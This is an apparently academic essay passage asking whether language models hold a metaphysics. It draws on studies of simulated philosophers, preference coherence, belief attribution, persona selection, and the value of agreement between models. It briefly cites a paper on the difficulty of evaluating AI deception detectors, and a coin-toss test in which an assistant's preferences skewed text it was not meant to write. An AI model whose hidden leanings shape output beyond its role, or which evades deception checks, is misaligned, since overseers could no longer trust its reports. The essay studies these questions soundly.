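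### Philosophers who agree too neatly

Coherence requires more than obeying these rules, because a person's beliefs also tend to support one another. In the data Shi and Haupt (2026) collected for *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, physicalism and atheism have a correlation of about 0.52. A physicalist about the mind doesn't logically have to be an atheist, but the two views share some arguments. A correlation of this size still leaves many exceptions.

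Shi and Haupt used this data to test whether models can simulate philosophers. They told seven models, one of them a fine-tuned copy of another, to answer the PhilPapers questions as each of 277 philosophers, using the philosophers' public profiles. A prompt might describe the model as a professional philosopher at a certain university, with a doctorate from another, and list the person's specialisms and interests. They then compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

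The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another less than the real ones did. The variance in their answers to a question was between 0.026 and 0.043, compared with 0.062 for the real philosophers. Their views in different fields were also more strongly correlated. Six underlying dimensions account for 28 to 34 per cent of the variation in answers among simulated philosophers, compared with 22 per cent among real ones.

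The clearest exaggerations were in the links between philosophers' specialisms and their views. GPT-5.1 nearly always gave philosophers of biology the biological view of personal identity, a correlation of 0.93, but the full PhilPapers Survey reports no significant link between the two. The model seems to have matched the word "biology" with the word "biological". It was right about some other specialists, such as philosophers of religion, whom it made theists. In the full survey, 77.8 per cent of them are.

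Some of this neatness may come from the method. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so a model that estimated that 60 per cent of philosophers with a certain profile were physicalists would make every one of them a physicalist. The comparison with real philosophers is also imprecise, because 81 per cent of the real philosophers' answers were missing. If they had skipped questions at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in any given pair, which is too few for a reliable correlation. The exaggeration is also confined to the strongest links. Averaged over all the links between backgrounds and views, the correlations were slightly weaker among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones.

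Even with these reservations, the results give reason for caution about treating consistent answers as evidence of reasoning. Textbooks group philosophical positions together, so that a physicalist is also an atheist who thinks the mind is like a program. A model that has learned these groupings can answer consistently without working out how its answers bear on one another. It might score higher on a test of coherence than a philosopher who has reached an unusual combination of views by thinking about each one.

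A researcher can test for coherence by giving the model a combination of views that textbooks rarely describe. For example, a model told to answer as an atheist who believes that numbers exist outside space and time should deny that everything is physical, without claiming that souls exist. If it returns to physicalism or adds a spiritual dimension, it is following a stereotype. The researcher can also test the model's default answers. If the model endorses physicalism, the researcher can ask it about an unfamiliar case, such as an exact copy of a dead woman's brain, and check whether its answer follows from its earlier ones.

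Every prompt in the study told the model whom to imitate, so the answers show how it predicts philosophers with certain backgrounds would answer, not its own positions. A model could give stereotyped answers when imitating these 277 people and still give loosely connected answers when not told to imitate anyone, or the reverse.

### Whether coherent preferences are enough

The strongest claim that models have coherent outlooks comes from research on their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers drew the pairs from 500 outcomes and presented them in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

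By coherent preferences they mean preferences that are complete and transitive. They are complete if the model either prefers one outcome or is indifferent for every pair, and transitive if a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Anyone with such preferences can be described by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because real answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

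P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

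The widely discussed result that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life seems to depend on forcing the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference", it ranked no country's lives above another's. A model that is close to indifferent but has to write "A" or "B" may lean slightly one way, and the formula turns many slight leanings into a utility. The prompt also makes the model's preferences look more complete than they are, since the model has no way to answer that two outcomes are incomparable.

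A program can also avoid cycles without having anything we would call values. For example, it could always prefer the outcome with the longer description. But a rule like that would not explain two other results from Mazeika and colleagues. The utility that larger models gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of their utilities for individual candidates, weighted by each candidate's chances. And when models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. There is therefore good evidence that larger models have more orderly preferences, but weaker evidence that any particular ranking would hold if the format changed.

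Orderly preferences don't imply a coherent metaphysics, because ranking outcomes doesn't require a consistent account of what exists. Model A could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still give physicalism 0.8 and the survival of the soul 0.4. A Catholic and a humanist could also rank the outcomes in the same order while disagreeing about the soul.

Preferences are more closely connected to beliefs when the choices are bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage showed that people whose preferences among bets meet strict enough conditions must choose as if they had coherent probabilities. The election result is a small example, since a model needs some idea of each candidate's chances to value a Democratic win correctly. A researcher could therefore offer a model bets on physicalism, the soul and rebirth, and work out the probabilities from its choices. Mazeika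 and colleagues did not do this. It would be a useful way to check whether a model's choices match the probabilities it states, although nobody alive can settle a bet on the soul, unlike a bet on an election.

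## Whether a model can be said to hold a metaphysics

Holding a view requires someone or something that holds it, as well as coherent answers. A printed copy of the Catechism would pass most tests of stability and coherence, because its answers never change and they fit together, but nobody thinks the book believes in the soul.

In an imaginary case, a researcher asks a model in English, in 100 separate conversations, whether the human mind is entirely physical, and its answer is yes in 80 of them. She then asks the same question in 100 new conversations that begin with the sentence "You are a philosopher". This time only 20 answers are yes, and the other 80 are that experience is something over and above the brain. Does the model hold that the mind is physical? The case exaggerates a real effect found by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, in which the same opening sentence moved models towards a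 spiritual account of reality.

### What the words are committed to

In his 1948 essay "On What There Is", the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a way to work out what a set of statements says exists. One restates them using "there is an *x* such that" and asks what would have to exist for them to be true. Someone who says that there are prime numbers above a million is committed to numbers. Someone who says that some dogs are white is committed to dogs, but not to a further thing called whiteness. If *Mx* means that *x* is mental and *Px* that *x* is physical, the model's two answers are

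¬∃*x* (*Mx* ∧ ¬*Px*)  and  ∃*x* (*Mx* ∧ ¬*Px*)

The first rules out non-physical minds and experiences. The second can only be true if at least one such thing exists.

Quine's method identifies what must exist for a doctrine to be true, not whether the person reciting it believes it. An actor playing a friar may speak lines that commit the friar to the existence of purgatory, whatever the actor himself believes. Similarly, 80 of the model's first 100 answers are physicalist statements, but whether anything believes them is still an open question.

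The method also explains why a training corpus has no ontology of its own. If it includes both theist and atheist books, some of its sentences are true only if God exists and others only if God doesn't. They can't all be true, so there is no list of things that would have to exist for the whole corpus to be true, even if each book has a definite commitment. The model's 200 answers taken together have no ontology for the same reason.

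### A representation inside the network

On one account, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and guides behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models have the representations this account needs. They argue that models' internal states meet five conditions drawn from theories of representation: they carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as training.

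*The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, describes a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then used a *probe*, a separate program that reads a network's internal activity. It identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This shows that the network's activity contained this information, but not that the network used it. The researchers then altered the activity so that it represented a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match.

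In the imaginary case, a researcher would look for an internal state that represents the mind as physical, and check whether it changes when the prompt includes "You are a philosopher". If the answers change but the state doesn't, the result is closer to role play, while a change in both is closer to a change of belief. The network may also have no such state, only learned links between the word "philosopher" and certain ways of writing about experience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell whether a new context has changed a model's beliefs or only started a role play.

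Finding the state would be harder than it was for Othello, where researchers could check the probe's readings against the actual board, because nobody can supply a list of metaphysical claims correctly marked true and false. A researcher could train a probe on uncontroversial facts and then apply it to physicalism, but Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect truth did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something else, such as simple positive sentences like those on Wikipedia.

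A better approach is to change one of the model's internal states and see how its answers change. If its answers about the mind shifted, and its answers about brain damage, ghosts and copied brains also shifted in the directions that physicalism implies, the state would be a good candidate for a belief. The closest existing result is probably from Kim and colleagues, who found that making models more inclined to call themselves conscious also made them more likely to affirm life after death. A general tendency to say yes could explain part of that effect.

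### A disposition to speak and act

Another account ignores the inside of the network and treats believing that the mind is physical as being disposed to say so, draw the appropriate conclusions and act accordingly. These dispositions can have exceptions. A barrister may argue that a client is innocent without believing it, because she has a reason to say what she doesn't think. But the sentence "You are a philosopher" gives nobody a reason to conceal physicalism, since the view is common among philosophers.

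The change of answer is therefore evidence against the belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this type of argument the "robustness strategy", in which a critic shows that some humanlike behaviour breaks down too easily to support the claim that a model has a mind. But the argument may apply to only some subjects. If the same model still answers that water contains hydrogen when told that it is a philosopher, it may have the dispositions that go with believing this but lack the ones that go with believing physicalism. A researcher could test this by adding the sentence about being a philosopher to 100 chemistry questions.

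Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have sufficiently robust dispositions to act. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests planning, but is not decisive. There is even less evidence about metaphysics, because researchers have mostly recorded what models say. It would help to test whether a model that calls the mind physical also acts on this view when nobody mentions the question. For example, researchers could ask it to divide a budget between proposals to study near-death experiences, where some proposals assume that consciousness can leave the body.

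Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared models' outlook with their conduct. They gave models a 171-word "contemplative" prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. The prompt changed the models' answers on more than half of the positions in the worldview survey. It also greatly increased the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely, while adding few refusals of harmless ones. Across the prompts tested, the models that moved furthest towards moral relativism tended to gain the most in safety (correlation 0.66).

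There are simpler explanations for this apparent effect of a worldview on behaviour. A prompt that recommends boundless care could make a model more careful without first changing its view of reality. The shift towards relativism also correlated with refusing harmless requests (0.53), so part of the pattern may be a general reluctance to help. And one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, became harder to misuse after a conversation about arithmetic.

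### Whatever best predicts the behaviour

Interpretationists say that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

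They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

odds of acting = *c* × (odds of *z*)ᵇ

where *c* and *b* are constants estimated from the model's behaviour. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. A model that thinks a patient has kidney disease with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds that it orders the test are 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. At a probability of 0.5, it orders the test half the time. If one number can't predict the different decisions, the model isn't acting on a single belief about the patient.

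Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, they ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that belief is a useful idea for explaining capable models' decisions about patients and games, but the study didn't include metaphysics.

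To extend the method, a researcher could write several hundred claims about mind, time, God and numbers, and ask the model for a probability, a bet and a piece of advice based on each. Suppose she found that no single degree of belief in physicalism predicted both the model's default answers and its answers when prompted to speak as a philosopher. She could instead attribute a different degree of belief to the model in each condition. That would predict the answers she already has, but so would the hypothesis that the model writes whatever the described speaker would probably write. To choose between these hypotheses, she would need to test the model in new situations where their predictions differ.

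In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to use this account without settling what real belief is. He describes the systems we talk to as having *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it also has a genuine belief. In a conversation where a model says that the mind is physical, explains why and answers follow-up questions accordingly, it has a quasi-belief in physicalism.

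The standard for having a quasi-belief or quasi-desire is easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a real belief or only a quasi-belief. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to cite the model as another physicalist, though it may not matter to someone who wants to predict what the model will tell its users.

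### Role play and the Assistant

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot plays a character, and that beliefs belong to the character in roughly the way that jealousy belongs to Othello. Their example is a game of twenty questions, in which an honest human player thinks of an object at the start. A model may not settle on an object until the user gives up, when it produces one that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the object may be different.

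The same test would work on a metaphysics. When a model playing a philosopher says that experience is more than the brain, the researcher could ask which theory it accepts and generate the reply 50 times. Some replies might defend an immaterial soul, and others might make consciousness a basic property of matter. All would be consistent with the first answer, so the model would have denied physicalism without settling on an alternative. If nearly all the replies gave the same theory, it would be more plausible that the first answer already depended on that theory.

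Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea of role play into an account of training. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would reply that way. They attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network that simulates it.

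A toy calculation shows how this could produce the imaginary case. Suppose there are only two possible characters, a science teacher who always says that the mind is physical and a mystic who always denies it, and that the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Developers then train it on a reply that the teacher would give with probability 0.8 and the mystic with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the teacher becomes

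(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so the model says that the mind is physical in 80 per cent of conversations. Now suppose that, in the training corpus, people address mystics as philosophers 16 times as often as they do science teachers. After the sentence "You are a philosopher", the probability of the teacher falls to

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16) = 0.2

The model's answers reverse, although neither character has changed its mind and the weights are the same as before.

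In one experiment that fits this account, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, giving the number of American states as 38. This makes sense if the training was evidence about who was speaking. It also suggests that narrow training on style could change a model's metaphysics. A model trained to write like a Victorian clergyman might start affirming the soul even if none of the training examples were about souls.

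*The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as leaving a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. It does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, or that the Assistant explains everything a model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure where current models lie between the extremes of a network with aims of its own, which uses the Assistant as a mask, and a neutral simulator, which has no views except those of its characters.

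Their most relevant evidence is a coin-toss test. A user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically showed no such preference. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

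A researcher could look for a similar effect in metaphysics by giving the finished model the first halves of two unsigned essays on the mind, one dualist and one physicalist, with no user or assistant in the text. If the model continues each essay in line with that essay's position, the model's default answer probably belongs to the Assistant character. If it tends to steer both essays towards physicalism, and the base model doesn't, the lean extends beyond that character.

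### Who or what would hold the view

It is more accurate to say that a model's *weights* can produce both physicalist and dualist answers, and tend to produce one of them when the prompt is plain, than to say that they hold a metaphysics. The weights are the most obvious candidate for holding one because they persist between conversations. But the same weights can produce a physicalist answer for one user and a dualist answer for another at the same moment. If each answer expressed a belief of the weights, they would believe a contradiction.

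Attributing the metaphysics to a *single conversation* avoids the contradiction. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The 200 conversations would then involve 200 such entities, and 100 of them could accept physicalism while the rest reject it. But each would hold its view only as long as its conversation lasts, and the view may change even during that time. Smolin and Wilder found that models' inferred beliefs changed meaningfully while the models reasoned about a case.

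The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that such an entity may not exist. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) summarise his argument that several models may help produce one character in one conversation, so there is no single mind to identify with the character. They reject the conclusion that the character is only the user's projection. Birch's objection is more damaging if a belief has to be a particular state inside a particular network than if it is a pattern in what the character says and does.

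The *Assistant persona* lasts longer than a conversation and is more specific than the weights. People usually mean this persona when they ask what Claude or ChatGPT thinks. It is also the best candidate for what holds a metaphysics in the imaginary case, provided that the second 100 conversations involve a different character. If the Assistant is only playing a part, as a teacher might in class, its own view could be unchanged. If the prompt has changed what the Assistant itself affirms, its physicalism was never firm. The researcher could ask the model to step out of the role at the end of each conversation and answer again, though it might only take on another role.

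The developer selects the Assistant's character and is responsible for the result, but this doesn't make the developer a physicalist. A company's staff may disagree about the mind, and its written principles may require the model to stay neutral. Its training choices can still produce a lean toward physicalism that nobody there intended. If internal documents showed that the company had decided the model should teach physicalism, the model's physicalist answers would express company policy, but the staff could still reject physicalism.

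### The case for and the case against

Someone who thinks that present models hold a metaphysics can appeal to an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, which Millière and Buckner describe. They argue that we are justified in saying that chatbots answer questions, just as people do. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so we are justified in attributing those to chatbots too. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about representations and Smolin and Wilder's evidence about decisions support taking these attributions literally. Inconsistent answers don't rule out beliefs, since people also change their answers with the wording of a question and the company they are in. On this view, the Assistant is a casual physicalist, like many people who have never studied philosophy.

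The most radical view is that a language model's words have no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that outputs "the mind is physical" expresses no view. Other philosophers think that a model's words can inherit their meaning from the human writing it learned from. This seems right to the extent that users understand the sentence. But inherited meaning isn't enough for belief, because a photocopy of the Catechism has it too and doesn't believe anything.

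A more modest objection is harder to answer. Even if models have beliefs about kidney disease and chess openings, they may not have a metaphysics, which has to connect answers about many things and hold up when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. In the imaginary case, four words reverse the answer. If a person's opinion of the mind depended on whether she was called a philosopher, we would say she had no settled opinion, however fluently she defended each side. The evidence that capable models act on beliefs also comes from questions with checkable answers. Training can reward a model for getting those right, but nothing comparable rewards it for being right about the mind.

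On present evidence, the objection is stronger. An assistant can have a default position on a metaphysical question, and a quasi-belief that lasts through a conversation. To call this a metaphysics, one would need to find an internal state that shapes the model's advice and decisions more widely. If the view were physicalism, for example, altering that state should change the model's answers on matters it had not been asked about before, in the way physicalism implies, and should still do so when the prompt gives the model another job. Researchers already have methods for altering such states, but no published study seems to have run this test for a view about what exists.

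## Why a broad corpus is not evidence for an ontology

A user who asks a model what happens at death may trust its answer because its developer trained it on a large share of what people have written. A priest speaks for one tradition and a professor for one discipline, but the model seems to draw on all of them.

There are at least three ways to argue from this impression that the model's answer should be believed. The answer might reflect what all traditions share. It might be neutral because the training data includes every side. Or several such models might agree, which would suggest that they are right. People who rely on these arguments seldom state their premises, so the fuller versions are reconstructions.

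### A core that all traditions share

The argument for a common core has two premises.

1. The corpus contains the writings of every tradition.
2. Training keeps what these writings have in common and cancels what is peculiar to each.

So a default answer expresses what all traditions share.

The first premise leaves out traditions handed down mainly by speech and ritual. The second misdescribes training, which improves a model's predictions of each text, partly by capturing differences between traditions. A model that continued a catechism and a Buddhist dialogue the same way would predict both badly. Training therefore preserves many of these differences, and a plain prompt tends to produce the answer the model weights most heavily, whether or not other traditions accept it.

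Humanists, Catholics, Advaitins and Theravada Buddhists all accept, at least in everyday terms, that a person's body stops working at death. They disagree about whether anything continues, and about whether there was a self to begin with. If a model's answer were limited to what they all accept, it would offer a bereaved user almost nothing. If it adds that consciousness ends with the brain, or that death is a passage to something else, it goes beyond what they share.

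A defender could reply that the core lies in the experiences of mystics rather than in doctrines. Aldous Huxley made the best-known case for this in *The Perennial Philosophy* (1945), an anthology of mystical writings with commentary. He held that a divine reality underlies things, lives and minds, that the soul contains something similar or even identical to it, and that the purpose of human life is to know it. This is itself a metaphysics, and it competes with others. An Advaitin could accept most of it, but a Catholic would deny that any part of the soul is identical with God, a Theravada Buddhist would deny both the soul and the divine reality, and a humanist would reject all of it.

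In his 1978 essay "Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism", the philosopher Steven Katz attacked the idea that mystics of different traditions share a common experience. He argued that no experience is unmediated, so a tradition shapes what its mystics experience as well as how they later describe it. On his account, Jewish mystics experience closeness to a God who remains distinct from them, while Buddhists who have spent years learning that there is no self experience its absence. Katz thought these were two different experiences, whereas a perennialist treats them as two descriptions of the same one.

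Some of Katz's critics disputed his examples. The historian Moshe Idel pointed to Jewish texts that do describe union with God. Robert Forman, who edited *The Problem of Pure Consciousness* (1990), appealed to reports of being awake with no thoughts, perceptions or feelings. An experience with no content would give a tradition nothing to shape. Katz's side can answer that people report these episodes from memory, in words they learned from a tradition. The dispute is still open, and even if Forman were right, that would not show which ontology is correct, because an Advaitin could take an hour of empty wakefulness as a glimpse of brahman and a naturalist could take it as an unusual state of the brain.

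A language model can't help settle whether all religions point to one reality, because it is trained on reports of mystical experiences and not on the experiences themselves. The perennialists' best evidence that they do is that people with little or no contact with each other gave similar accounts. A model's corpus may contain all those accounts together with Huxley's commentary on them. If the model answers that all religions point to one reality, the simplest explanation is that many modern books make the same claim.

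### An answer that takes no side

The argument for neutrality also begins with breadth.

1. The corpus includes every side of the dispute.
2. The opposing leans cancel out.

So the resulting answer takes no side.

A corpus can include every side without giving each equal weight, and real corpora contain more text from some languages and sources than from others. A developer could try to correct this by giving every tradition an equal amount of text, but would first have to decide how to count traditions. None of the following three counts is neutral. If naturalism, Christianity, Advaita and Theravada Buddhism count as four, a quarter of the text comes from naturalists. If Christianity counts as three traditions (Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant), the naturalists' share falls to one-sixth. If Christianity counts once but naturalism is divided into physicalism, secular humanism and the ancient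 Indian Carvaka school, their share rises to one-half.

Giving competing views equal weight would not make a model's answer true. If a corpus gave equal space to astronomers who say the planets orbit the sun and astronomers who say they orbit the earth, a model might learn to give each view a probability of 0.5, although the evidence overwhelmingly favours the sun. Some disputes also have no halfway point, as when Advaitins hold that there is one real self and Theravada Buddhists hold that there is none.

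A model can avoid taking sides by reporting each view without asserting any of them. That behavior would probably come from post-training or the prompt, because a broad corpus also contains plenty of one-sided prose to imitate.

### What agreement can show

The argument from agreement deserves more attention, because people rightly use it elsewhere.

1. Models from different developers give the same answer.
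2. Sources that work separately seldom make the same mistake.

So the answer is probably true.

This is why patients seek second opinions and engineers build systems in which several language models vote. The argument might seem to support, for example, the view that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the ego, which all eight models chose in the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues.

Bayes' rule shows when agreement should change someone's mind:

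odds after = odds before × P(agreement | claim true) / P(agreement | claim false)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If ten working thermometers read 20 degrees, the ratio favoring 20 degrees over 5 is enormous, because they would almost certainly have read something else in a 5-degree room. For physicalism, the ratio depends on what the models would have answered if it were false. Suppose that souls exist but leave no trace that anyone has recorded. People would have written the same books and websites, and developers would have trained the same models on them. If the chance that the models agree on physicalism is 0.9 with or without such souls, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so someone who started at 3 to 1 stays at 3 to 1.

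This example assumes that what people write doesn't depend at all on whether there are souls, which a critic could fairly reject. Perhaps dualism would have won more converts if it were true, because some of its predictions would have come out right. Suppose a mostly physicalist literature is 1.5 times as likely if physicalism is true as it is if dualism is true. Even odds on physicalism would then rise to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60 per cent.

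The literature produces that gain, however, and a reader who has already taken account of it can't count it again when a model trained on it gives a physicalist answer. Let *H* be the claim, *A* the model's answer and *T* the training text. If the truth of *H* can affect the answer only through the text, then

P(*A* | *T*, *H*) = P(*A* | *T*, ¬*H*)

and the likelihood ratio is 1 for anyone who knows the text. The model is then like a newspaper that reprints a report from a news agency. It can tell readers what the agency reported, but it is no second witness to the event.

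Nobody has read a whole training corpus, though, or thought through everything that follows from it. A model could combine two old arguments into a new one that changes a philosopher's mind. The philosopher could then check the argument itself, which would be just as strong if one of her students had thought of it.

### How many witnesses eight models make

Even if one model's answer carries some evidence, eight models don't carry eight times as much unless their errors are independent. Suppose that the errors of *n* models each have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses to which the models are equivalent:

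*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With eight models and a correlation *r* of 0.8, *m* is 8 / 6.6, or about 1.2. Adding more models barely increases *m*, since it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | Eight models count as | Upper limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If one model's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, agreement from eight independent models would raise even odds to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. Eight models that count as only 1.2 independent models would raise them to roughly 1.6 to 1. If the ratio for one model is 1, the odds stay the same however many models agree.

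The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no questions about God. Nobody can measure *r* for metaphysics, because that would require a list of correct answers. The best substitute is to see how often models make the same mistakes on questions whose answers people can check.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 fairly small open models. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. When they first averaged each model's answers to a question, the correlation was 0.83, although a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. All the models'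 estimates were also skewed towards about a million. After correcting for this and using measures less sensitive to questions with extreme answers, they still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. A figure of 0.8 may therefore be somewhat high, but even at 0.6, eight models count as only 1.5 independent witnesses.

Asking one model many times helped even less. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, but would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Three rounds of debate among copies removed 93 per cent of the disagreement within a team but left their shared error almost unchanged. So a panel of models that discusses a question until all of them agree may be hardly more accurate than it was before. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't tell whether the shared errors come from similar training text or from the questions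 themselves.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure is harder to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If three forecasters chose their probabilities independently and without any knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. The real forecasts were much better informed, but the example shows that a high correlation of this kind doesn't prove that models share misconceptions.

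Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because models can be wrong in different ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote could explain some of that shortfall, but not why the wrong answers matched. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

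Metaphysical questions may be more like open-ended requests than legal examinations. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests with many good answers. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some pairs shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

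These similarities measure how close two texts are in meaning and style, and texts can be close without sharing an error, so it would be a mistake to use them as *r* in the formula. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that replies with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 just because they answered the same request. But pairs of replies in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so some convergence remained. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether people would converge less.

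When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Their agreement does not support the view that time really passes, because writers would have called time a river even if its passage were an illusion.

### Networks that arrange things alike

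Another form of the argument from agreement is based on the models' internal representations instead of their answers. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and inputs that it treats alike tend to be close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that different networks' arrangements of these points are becoming more alike. As image models and language models get larger, the distances between items in one kind of model become more similar to those in the other. If pictures of a candle and a lamp are close together in an image model, their captions tend to be close together in a language model.

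Huh and colleagues suggest that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. Their hypothesis is the closest in the research literature to the claim that agreement among models reveals what is real, although it is about representations, not answers to questions about God or the soul. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) states the expectation behind such arguments, that networks of different designs should converge if they discover real patterns. But convergence could have other causes, so it supports realism only if it would be less likely without real patterns.

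Later researchers have questioned how far the convergence goes. Two large networks can get a high similarity score partly by chance. To correct for this, one can measure the score after shuffling the items, so that the candle in one network is matched with, say, a horse in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, used this method. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Larger networks were still more alike in which items are near neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

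That conclusion may not be final. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep the best match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting this best match for chance can itself remove the trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats convergence as well established but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

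If image and language models converged completely, their agreement would be fairly good evidence about candles and lamps, because light from real ones helped produce the photographs. Nobody can photograph a soul or brahman, so the models can learn about these only from what people have written, drawn or built. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For text, that structure includes the beliefs and habits of writers. Every good language model should represent unicorns as having one horn because writers agree that they do, even though unicorns don't exist.

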